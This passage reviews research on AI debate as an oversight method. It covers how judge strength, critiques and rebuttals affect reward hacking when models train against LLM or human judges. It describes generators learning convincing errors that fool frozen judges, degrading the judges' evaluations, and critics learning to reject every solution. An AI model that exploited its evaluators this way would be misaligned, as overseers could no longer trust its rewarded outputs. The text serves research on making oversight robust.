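The judge stays the same and its approval rises throughout training, but reward hacking leaves the model nearly always wrong. In the long run, the judge's initial accuracy matters less than the fact that it accepts the convincing errors 5 percentage points more often than correct answers. A critic would prevent this collapse if it got the judge to accept only 85% of the convincing errors while still accepting as many correct answers. A better judge could do the same without a critic.

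Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, show formally that a few errors in judgement can cause a large error in what a model learns. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that, within a family of models, models learn to exploit weaker judges faster, while changing the size of the trained model has mixed effects. The study controls for the gap between model and judge by including pairs with the same gap. An experiment would also have to vary the protocol to show whether it helps weak judges more.

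### Gemini with and without a critic

In their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the validation problems by itself. The model it supervised started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

The researchers compared three protocols. In A, the generator writes a solution and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct. AB adds a critique, and ABA adds the generator's rebuttal. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly. That run gives an approximate upper limit for the three protocols. A developer would keep only the generator's solutions after training, so the critiques are useful only if they improve the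 reward.

| Reward from | Peak accuracy | Accuracy after the peak | Judge's correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, solution only | 72.6% | Falls | Falls steadily |
| Judge, with critique | 74.7% | Holds | Stable for much longer |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Levels off | No judge |

Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the Matthews correlation during training. At the peak, debate recovered 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on correct answers.

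The 2.1-point difference in peak accuracy understates debate's advantage. It compares the protocols at their peaks, which a developer without the correct answers couldn't identify because the reward keeps rising after accuracy starts to fall. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

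Slower learning may also partly explain why the generator took longer to exploit the judge's errors under debate. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the generator's solutions, so the generator had less opportunity to learn those errors in the same number of steps. Slower learning doesn't explain the higher peak as easily.

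In one published example, the judge missed an error in the generator's answer to a counting problem. During the day, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile in order, and the secretary types whichever is on top. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the task is to count the possible orders in which the typing might continue after lunch. The generator assumed that letter 9 always comes first and answered 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or the boss may deliver it later in the afternoon, so the correct answer is 704. The judge repeated the generator's assumption and accepted the answer. In a debate about another problem, the generator gave a minimum value that no permitted numbers could produce. The critic pointed this out in fewer than 100 words, and the judge rejected the solution.

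Although the judge was frozen, its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial as training on solutions alone went on. In effect, the generator had learned to write solutions that made the judge weaker.

Such weaknesses also seem to carry over between problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the skill of convincing the judge transferred to new problems better than mathematical skill did. They suggest a judge's errors may be similar across problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could affect the model's answers to many others.

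Kenton and colleagues also showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and asked it to choose the better one, somewhat as in double consultancy. The generator exploited this judge faster than one that saw a single solution, so giving the judge more to read isn't enough to prevent exploitation.

### A weaker judge gains more from a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues expected extra rounds of debate to be most useful to a judge that couldn't solve the problems itself. To test this, they weakened the same judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words.

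| | Standard judge | Weakened judge |
|---|---|---|
| Solution only | Correlation falls steadily | Least stable of the three protocols |
| With critique | Stable for much longer | More stable, but much less so than the standard judge |
| With critique and rebuttal | No better than with critique alone | Most stable |

The weakened judge did best with ABA, then AB, then A, both in how well its correlation with the truth held up and in the accuracy of the trained generator. With a rebuttal, it produced a generator nearly as accurate as the one the standard judge produced with only a critique. The weakened judge's correlation started lower but fell at a similar rate, which suggests that the rate of decline may matter more for final accuracy than the starting level.

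The rebuttal therefore helped the weakened judge but not the standard one, so rebuttals and judge strength are substitutes here. This is the clearest case of substitution among the training experiments because both judges are the same model, with the same knowledge, and differ only in how much they can reason and write. In one-off judging, by contrast, Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added nothing.

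The result covers one kind of task and two settings of one judge, and the paper presents it only as curves. It also concerns only the rebuttal. A critique helped both judges, and Kenton and colleagues don't report numbers that would show which gained more. The standard judge gained nothing from a rebuttal in preliminary experiments, where the critique alone kept its verdicts accurate, but longer training might have changed that. In a post about the paper, Kenton and colleagues suggest that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something else prevents it. If so, a stronger judge would still need more help eventually, just later than a weaker one.

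It is also unclear why the rebuttal helped. It may have given the weakened judge useful mathematics, and the judge did pay more attention to mathematical details in these debates. But it also gave the generator the last word, which may simply have offset the critic's advantage in the shorter protocol. There, the critic could adapt its attack to a solution that the generator could no longer defend, and the weakened judge was easily swayed by false criticisms. The generator's rebuttals weren't especially honest, and Kenton and colleagues call the improvement only a tentative sign in favour of more debate rounds.

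### When the critic exploits the judge

Debate gives a second model a reason to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs with no limit on critique length, the critic soon won on almost every problem and the generator's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues therefore penalized critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They think critics will probably exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

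A word limit also prevents the critic from fully explaining a subtle flaw. Kenton and colleagues suggest that one solution is a judge strong enough to handle longer exchanges without being exploited. If that works, stronger judges would allow richer debates, so in this respect debate could help more as judges get stronger. Nobody has tested this by giving judges of different strengths different word limits.

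Judges can also respond too little to a good critic. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained critics using the correct answers. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions learned to classify them reasonably well, but one rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear reward, or too unlikely to change its verdict.

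A smaller experiment from 2026 shows what can happen when critics exploit the judge. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B as both proposer and critic on fairly hard problems from MATH, a standard set of competition questions. The judge was either Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model, or Qwen3-30B itself. With the weaker judge, debate produced more accurate solutions than training on the judge's verdict without a critic, but less accurate ones than training on correct answers. With the stronger judge, the protocols gave similar results, so debate again helped less when the judge was stronger. However, the researchers ran each condition only once, and the stronger judge could already classify solutions almost perfectly when training began.

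In the longer version of these debates, the critic learned to attack every solution, and both judges rejected more and more correct ones. This was more gradual and less extreme with the stronger judge. The proposer's solutions still kept improving.

That is possible because the proposer made eight attempts at each problem, and the training method compared each attempt's reward with the average of the eight. Suppose a judge under the critic's influence accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Most of its verdicts on correct solutions are mistaken, but a correct solution still earns four times as much reward on average as a wrong one. A protocol can therefore train a good proposer while making the judge's verdicts less reliable. Similarly, when Kenton and colleagues instructed both players to mislead the weakened judge, the judge's verdicts got worse, but the generator's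 peak accuracy was about the same as without those instructions.

Kenton and colleagues attribute some of the difference between the two experiments to the tasks. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the MATH problems, which they think is why the other researchers weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The order of speeches probably matters too, since the critic in the smaller experiment always spoke last, even after a rebuttal.

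### Selecting answers instead of training

Full training is expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment tested a substitute in 2026. A model writes many solutions to a problem, and the experimenter keeps the one the judge rates highest. Choosing from more solutions optimizes more strongly for the judge's rating, somewhat as longer training does. The experimenter can optimize a critic in the same way, by keeping the critique that lowers the judge's rating most.

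Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the proposer and the critic, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, which had to answer with a single word. On 10 programming problems, selecting more strictly by the judge's rating alone produced solutions that the judge rated higher but that were correct less often. Adding a critic reversed the loss of accuracy. On visual puzzles, selection improved accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programming and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs, where letting the proposer think for longer worked better than debate.

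On the programming problems, Arcadia Alignment also strengthened the judge by letting it reason before giving a verdict. Accuracy improved noticeably only when there was no critic. The critic therefore helped the stronger judge less, as also happened when Elasky and colleagues replaced their 35B judge with a larger one. Ten problems are too few to estimate how much less it helped.

Optimizing the critic made little difference. Telling a critic to attack the solution, without selecting for its effect on the judge, gave about the same accuracy as using the most damaging of ten critiques. A follow-up analysis found that averaging the judge's ratings over several critiques was usually more useful than picking the harshest one. These results seem to conflict with preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, in which frozen critics did about as well as or worse than having no critic. They concluded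 that the critic must train alongside the generator.

The two findings may be compatible. Selecting from 20 solutions can only reveal errors that the model already makes fairly often, whereas training can gradually build up behaviour that was extremely rare at first. A generator in training can therefore learn to get past a fixed critic, just as it learns to get past a fixed judge. Selection also treats each problem separately, so it can't show what happens when a model learns a trick on one problem and uses it on others. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't rule out small benefits from optimizing the critic.

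### Earlier training on hidden texts

The first training experiments used the QuALITY stories, again hidden from the judge. In a 2023 update from Anthropic, Ansh Radhakrishnan reported training a version of Claude 2 to argue for each answer. Each side made one argument without seeing the other's. Training made the debaters more convincing, but judges weren't clearly more accurate when the debaters were more skilful.

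Arnesen and colleagues then tried to train open models at New York University. In a preliminary report, the NYU Alignment Research Group said it had difficulty finding a usable judge. In informal tests with hidden stories, GPT-3.5 and two open models performed close to chance, so the group chose a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, which was more capable than the models it judged. The group suspected that the weaker judges lacked some minimum ability, and that this mattered more than the gap between judge and debaters. Informal tests can't show where such a minimum would lie.

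In the final experiment, Arnesen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to win debates against copies of itself. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only learned to imitate transcripts. Training consultants brought no such improvement. When Khan and colleagues selected persuasive arguments in earlier work, accuracy also rose in debate but fell in consultancy.

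The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story as before, while the trained consultants seemed to quote less. The debaters' new skills also worked on an untrained GPT-4o judge that wasn't used in their training. Their win rates with this judge and with the original judge had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants. The consultants had apparently learned more about the original judge's particular weaknesses.

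Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from presenting both sides. Averaged over training, the judge was right 77% of the time with debate, 75% with double consultancy and 68% with a single consultant. Debate beat double consultancy by only 2 points, so rebuttal can't have helped much. The judge was also stronger than the debaters, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a weak judge would do with strong debaters.

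### Training the judge

Developers can also strengthen a judge by training it. At Anthropic, Radhakrishnan trained the judge on the correct answers while the debaters were learning. For comparison, he trained a "blind" judge, which saw the same questions but no arguments.

| Training steps | Judge with arguments | Blind judge | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 |
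| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 |

The protocol's accuracy gain grew by 4.8 points as the judge received more training, which is the measure of judge strength here. The blind judge could memorize answers but had no way to learn about the stories in the 500 test questions. The evidence for the size of the increase is modest, because its standard error is about 4 points if we treat the four accuracies as independent.

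Training the judge can also reduce debate's advantage over consultancy, because a consultancy judge has more to learn. Arnesen and colleagues' judge agreed with the consultant 72% of the time before training. Training on human judgments of both debates and consultancies made it more accurate and better calibrated in both. Debate's advantage over a single consultant was then 9 points, compared with 22 for the untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge in Khan and colleagues' study. The two studies also used different debaters, so the judge's training may explain only part of the difference.

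A more controlled test from 2026 reused Irving and colleagues' game of revealing pixels. The judge had to classify an image after seeing four of its 36 patches. In consultancy, one player named a class and revealed all four patches, while in debate an opponent chose two of them. The researchers used a search to find strong moves against the judge, rather than training the players, and could vary how strong those moves were.

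The first experiments used a frozen judge trained on randomly chosen patches. As the consultant got stronger, accuracy fell by 3 to 23 percentage points across six image datasets. Accuracy changed much less in debate, and with the strongest players it was 5 to 23 points higher than in consultancy.

The researchers then trained a separate judge for each protocol, on the evidence that players chose in that protocol. Debate's advantage almost disappeared. On handwritten digits, for example, the player's answer was correct 94.4% of the time with consultancy and 94.1% with the best version of debate. Where debate did better, it led by about one percentage point at most. In this game, the opponent had apparently been useful mainly because it stopped the first player from exploiting the frozen judge's mistakes, which the trained judges no longer made.

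The results on images and stories differ partly because they use different baselines. The story experiments compare debate with a blind judge, which can't learn what is in the story. The image experiments compare it with a judge trained for consultancy, which can learn how a consultant chooses its evidence. Images are also a poor test of argument, because a debater can't explain a chain of reasoning by revealing a patch. Debate might still help a well-trained judge that has enough evidence but struggles to reason about it.

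Training a judge requires correct verdicts, which are scarce on the problems where developers most need oversight. Developers can train it on questions with known answers and hope that its skill transfers. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) note that such training can make small judges more accurate and less prone to common biases, and ask whether those judges still work on new questions and on the responses of later models. This is even harder for a judge used to train another model, because that model changes in response to the judge's verdicts.

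## Human judges and judges with wrong beliefs

A person can be a strong judge in some ways and a weak one in others. Suppose a judge has to evaluate the true claim that homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical masks. She may already know something about masks. She may also believe that masks work in general, which makes her reluctant to accept criticism of any mask. Her confidence in her first answer may not match her chance of being right, and she may not check what a debater tells her. Debate can supply knowledge she lacks, but it does little if she ignores the side she disagrees with.

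Model size doesn't directly measure any of these things. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to judge debates about COVID-19, and they were right 69.8% and 70.7% of the time, respectively. Telling GPT-4o to answer as a particular person, with a given age, politics and beliefs about the virus, raised its accuracy to between 77% and 79%, so the prompt affected accuracy more than model size did.

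Whether people or models judge better also depends on the task. People outperformed the model judges in Khan and colleagues' hidden-story experiments, but on questions about published facts, large models start with a large advantage because they have read about most of those facts.

### People judging unfamiliar science

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on ten scientific and technical topics that few of them knew well. Each person first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. They then answered a specific question on the same topic, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them and gave up. Next, they read a three-round debate between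 two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or questioned one copy in an assigned consultancy, and answered the specific question again. Their first answer to that question serves as a direct-answering baseline.

| | People | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, everyone | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16.3 |
| Debate, right general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | +8.5 |
| Debate, wrong general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | +24.4 |
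| Consultancy, everyone | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | −2.5 |
| Consultancy, right general belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% | −2.1 |
| Consultancy, wrong general belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% | −3.1 |

The overall gain from debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028). Consultancy raised people's confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale without making them more accurate.

The debate group, however, started with unusually low accuracy. Guessing would have given 50%, and the other groups began at 50% to 52%, so some of the 16-point gain may just be recovery from bad luck. Two further groups read debates in the same way and answered again before going on to a discussion. Across all 324 people in the three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of 10 points with a standard error of just under 3. This gain is smaller than the headline figure but is much stronger evidence that debate helped.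 Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain. The change in accuracy was about 13 points better with debate, with a standard error of about 8.

Debate corrected about a third of the wrong answers in both groups, 13 of 36 for people with the wrong general belief and 6 of 18 for people with the right one. People with the wrong belief gained almost three times as many points because they had more wrong answers to correct. This difference in points makes debate and judge strength look like substitutes, if holding the right belief counts as judge strength.

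Carro and colleagues also compared people by how confident they were before the debate. People who were less confident gained about 4 points more than those who were more confident, but chance could easily explain the difference.

### Eight models, and no clear order

Eight model judges read the same debates and also answered each question before and after reading. The last two columns of the table show how many of a judge's wrong answers debate corrected and how many of its right answers debate made wrong. Carro and colleagues don't report the counts needed to calculate these figures for the three small models.

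| Judge | Before | After | Gain | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (all 324) | 48.5% | 58.6% | +10.2 | 35% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | −9.6 | – | – |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −24.8 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | −11.6 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | +5.6 | 43% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | −6.3 | 18% | 10% |
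| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | −1.5 | 30% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 | 63% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3.0 | 43% | 0% |

(Rounding accounts for differences of 0.1.)

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. The three small models all lost more accuracy than any of the five large ones, which suggests that at the bottom of the range, debate works better as judges get stronger. Among the large models, starting accuracy predicts very little of the change. GPT-5.2 gained about 6 points and Claude Sonnet 4 lost about 6, although they started within half a point of each other.

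The small models' losses come mostly from a preference for whichever argument they read first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side came first and 42.4% when it came second. The first figure is higher than Llama's accuracy without the arguments. Gemma's scores were 67.7% and 27.3%. A judge that always picks the first argument scores 50%, whatever it knew beforehand. In tests with assigned beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant preference for either position. So for these small judges, the lower threshold may depend less on reasoning than on whether the judge can weigh both arguments evenly, regardless of order.

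Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best with a moderate gap in ability between judge and debaters, as in Kenton and colleagues' results. On this account, Claude Sonnet 4 was too close to the debaters and the small models were too far away. This explanation doesn't fit the rest of the table very well. GPT-5.2 is stronger than Claude Sonnet 4, so it should be at least as close to Claude Opus 4.5, yet it gained from debate. People also gained, though they presumably had the largest gap of all.

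### Do people really gain more than models?

The paper's title contrasts people with weaker models, but people began at about chance and the large models at 85% or more.

The table's two right-hand columns allow a rough correction for this. If each large model kept its own rates but started at 48.5%, as people did, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash would each gain 22 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro 29, GPT-4o 12 and Claude Sonnet 4 only 4. Four of the five would gain more than people did. If people started at 85% and kept their own rates, they would lose about 8 points.

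This correction is crude. The large models made only 14 to 30 mistakes each, so the shares corrected are imprecise, and those mistakes were probably on harder questions than the ones people got wrong. Many of the people's right answers were guesses, which are easy to give up. Still, the results give little reason to think that people use debates better than large models do. The contrast between people and small models is more reliable, because the small models lost accuracy even though they had plenty of room to improve. A developer who only wants correct verdicts on these questions should use a large model, since all five were more accurate before the debate than people were after it.

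Carro and colleagues tried to even out the starting points by prompting each model to hold either the right or the wrong general belief. This lowered the large models' average starting accuracy to 50–54%. Gemini 2.5 Pro then gained 10 points and GPT-4o gained 7, similar to the gain for people. The other three changed by 1.5 points or less.

Within those averages, GPT-5.2 improved from 86% to 99% when told to hold the right belief but fell from 17% to 6% when told to hold the wrong one. This is probably because the debate showed it which answer went with its assigned belief. The debaters had to argue consistently from one general belief or the other, so a judge playing a role could use their speeches to play it better. The prompt allowed the judge to change its mind for sufficiently strong reasons, but also instructed it to play the role authentically. A person who wrongly thinks that supersonic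 aircraft don't exist is not following such an instruction, so assigned beliefs may be a poor substitute for real ones.

### Juries

A developer can also strengthen human judgment by asking several people and taking the majority verdict. If three judges are each right with probability p and make independent mistakes, the majority is right with probability p²(3 − 2p). When each judge is right 59% of the time, the majority is right 63% of the time. When each is right only 45% of the time, the majority does worse, at about 43%. Near 50%, each additional point of individual accuracy adds about 1.5 points to the majority's accuracy.

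Carro and colleagues tested this by grouping the verdicts of 216 people who had read debates into 72 juries of three, whose members voted without meeting. Debate raised individual accuracy by 13.0 points and jury accuracy by 19.4, from 43.1% to 62.5%. The jury gain is almost exactly 1.5 times the individual gain, as the formula predicts. If we count a jury as a stronger judge than one person, debate and judge strength are complements here, because debate moved individual accuracy from just below 50% to above it. Among juries in which most members had the wrong general belief, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 41.7%, which is still below 50%, so adding more such people would not help.

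Giving more weight to confident members raised the juries' final accuracy to 65.3%, but these juries had also started higher and gained the same 19.4 points. Letting 127 people discuss the debate for a few minutes did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

Model juries did worse, probably because copies of one model don't make independent mistakes. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were assigned beliefs, their vote was only 3 points more accurate after a debate than before it, a difference that could be due to chance. Seven copies were not reliably better than three, and requiring three copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. A discussion helped panels of seven judges drawn from several models, whose accuracy rose from 58% to 64%. Those judges also had different personas, so the improvement may not be due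 only to the mixture of models.

### Mainstream and sceptical judges

Rahman and colleagues chose COVID-19, a subject on which people hold strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges assessed specific factual claims, such as the one about cloth masks, before and after hearing from GPT-4o. The model could cite web pages and acted either as two debaters or as one consultant with an assigned side.

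| | Mainstream | Sceptical | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 64.2% → 71.1% | 62.0% → 69.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Assigned consultancy | 63.4% → 55.9% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Debate's final advantage | 15.2 | 4.7 | 10.1 |

Debate raised accuracy by 7 points in both groups, compared with their own first answers. It appears to help better-informed people much more in the bottom row only because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. When judges began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, mainstream judges still had the right answer at the end only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. Sceptics seem to have been better at resisting a lone adviser, which left less room for a second debater to improve their accuracy. Even this difference between the groups is uncertain, because a test of whether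 belief changed the effect of the protocol gave p = 0.13.

Belief group is also a poor measure of a judge's strength. Before receiving any help, mainstream judges were right about 64% of the time and sceptics about 61%, a difference that could be due to chance. Someone can accept the scientific consensus in general and still misjudge a particular claim, especially one that seems to contradict it.

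Judges who began with low confidence, however, ended up 20 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, compared with 7 points for those who began with high confidence. This points towards substitutes, as does the weak trend in Carro and colleagues' data. But the percentages for the low-confidence group imply that it contained only 30 debates and 55 consultancies.

A flaw in the study's design probably inflates the results for debate throughout. All 68 people judged consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them to judge debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and more careful than the consultancy judges. Their first answers were only about 2 points more accurate, but careful people may differ from others more in how well they evaluate arguments than in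 what they already know.

Equal accuracy under debate also doesn't imply an equal gain over consultancy. With debate, Qwen2.5-7B was about as accurate as people and as GPT-4o without a persona, but it gained 19 points over consultancy, the most of any judge in the study, because it was nearly at chance with a consultant. GPT-4o with a persona scored 78.5% when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't, so letting debaters tailor their arguments to the judge didn't visibly reduce its accuracy.

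### Judges who know what the model thinks

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments in which people knew the model was usually right. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and the model's answer was right 75% of the time.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, then chatted with GPT-3.5 and answered again. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers, as in double consultancy. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71% overall, which was still significantly worse than accepting the model's answer. People who had read both arguments scored 73% and the rest scored 69%, and the two groups' improvements did not differ significantly. On the questions the model got wrong, though, those who had read the arguments were clearly more accurate. Kenton and colleagues found the same benefit for open debate with model judges.

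The second experiment gave people far more opportunity to check. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. They saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online. Half of them also received a list of research questions written by GPT-4, such as what a particular Lojban word means. The list made no difference. Accuracy was 73% with it and 74% without it. After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements, and a person who confirms some of them may come to trust the conclusion without checking the part that is wrong.

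Ten other people answered the same questions with online research but no AI help. They also averaged 73%, but they varied much more.

| | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 73% | 12 points |
| GPT-4's answer | 74% | 4 points |
| GPT-4's answer and research questions | 73% | 6 points |

The best two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answer. The worst two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the answer may have pulled everyone's score towards GPT-4's own 75%, helping weak researchers and holding back strong ones. Open consultancy would then be a substitute for human skill. But this evidence comes from ten people who were recruited separately and not assigned at random.

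### Nobody has varied human skill

None of these experiments varied both the protocol and people's skill or training. Carro and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues sorted people by belief and confidence. Recchia and colleagues measured numeracy and logical reasoning in their first experiment, and found that more numerate people were somewhat more accurate (a correlation of 0.25). They report no test of whether more numerate people gained more from reading both arguments. In their second experiment, neither legal nor medical experience predicted how much probability people gave to the correct answer.

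Self-reported skill looks even less useful. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports on 297 people who judged debates manipulated to exploit a cognitive bias. Their accuracy did not increase with experience of judging debates or taking part in them, or with familiarity with detective stories or the bias itself. Judges who gave either of the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time. After ordinary debates in Carro and colleagues' study, by contrast, keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61% to 74%. A developer who relies on confident judges is therefore assuming that the debaters haven't learned to exploit people's biases.

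One direct test would have law graduates and people with no legal training answer legal questions, both alone and with a debate. It would be better to train a randomly chosen half of a single group to judge debates, because random assignment would rule out other differences between the groups. If accuracy is around 70%, detecting a 10-point difference between the two groups' gains from debate requires about 660 independent verdicts for each combination of group and protocol, or roughly 2,600 in all. The real number would be higher because verdicts from the same person are not fully independent. But Recchia and colleagues collected about 5,000 verdicts in their second experiment, so a study of the necessary size is feasible.
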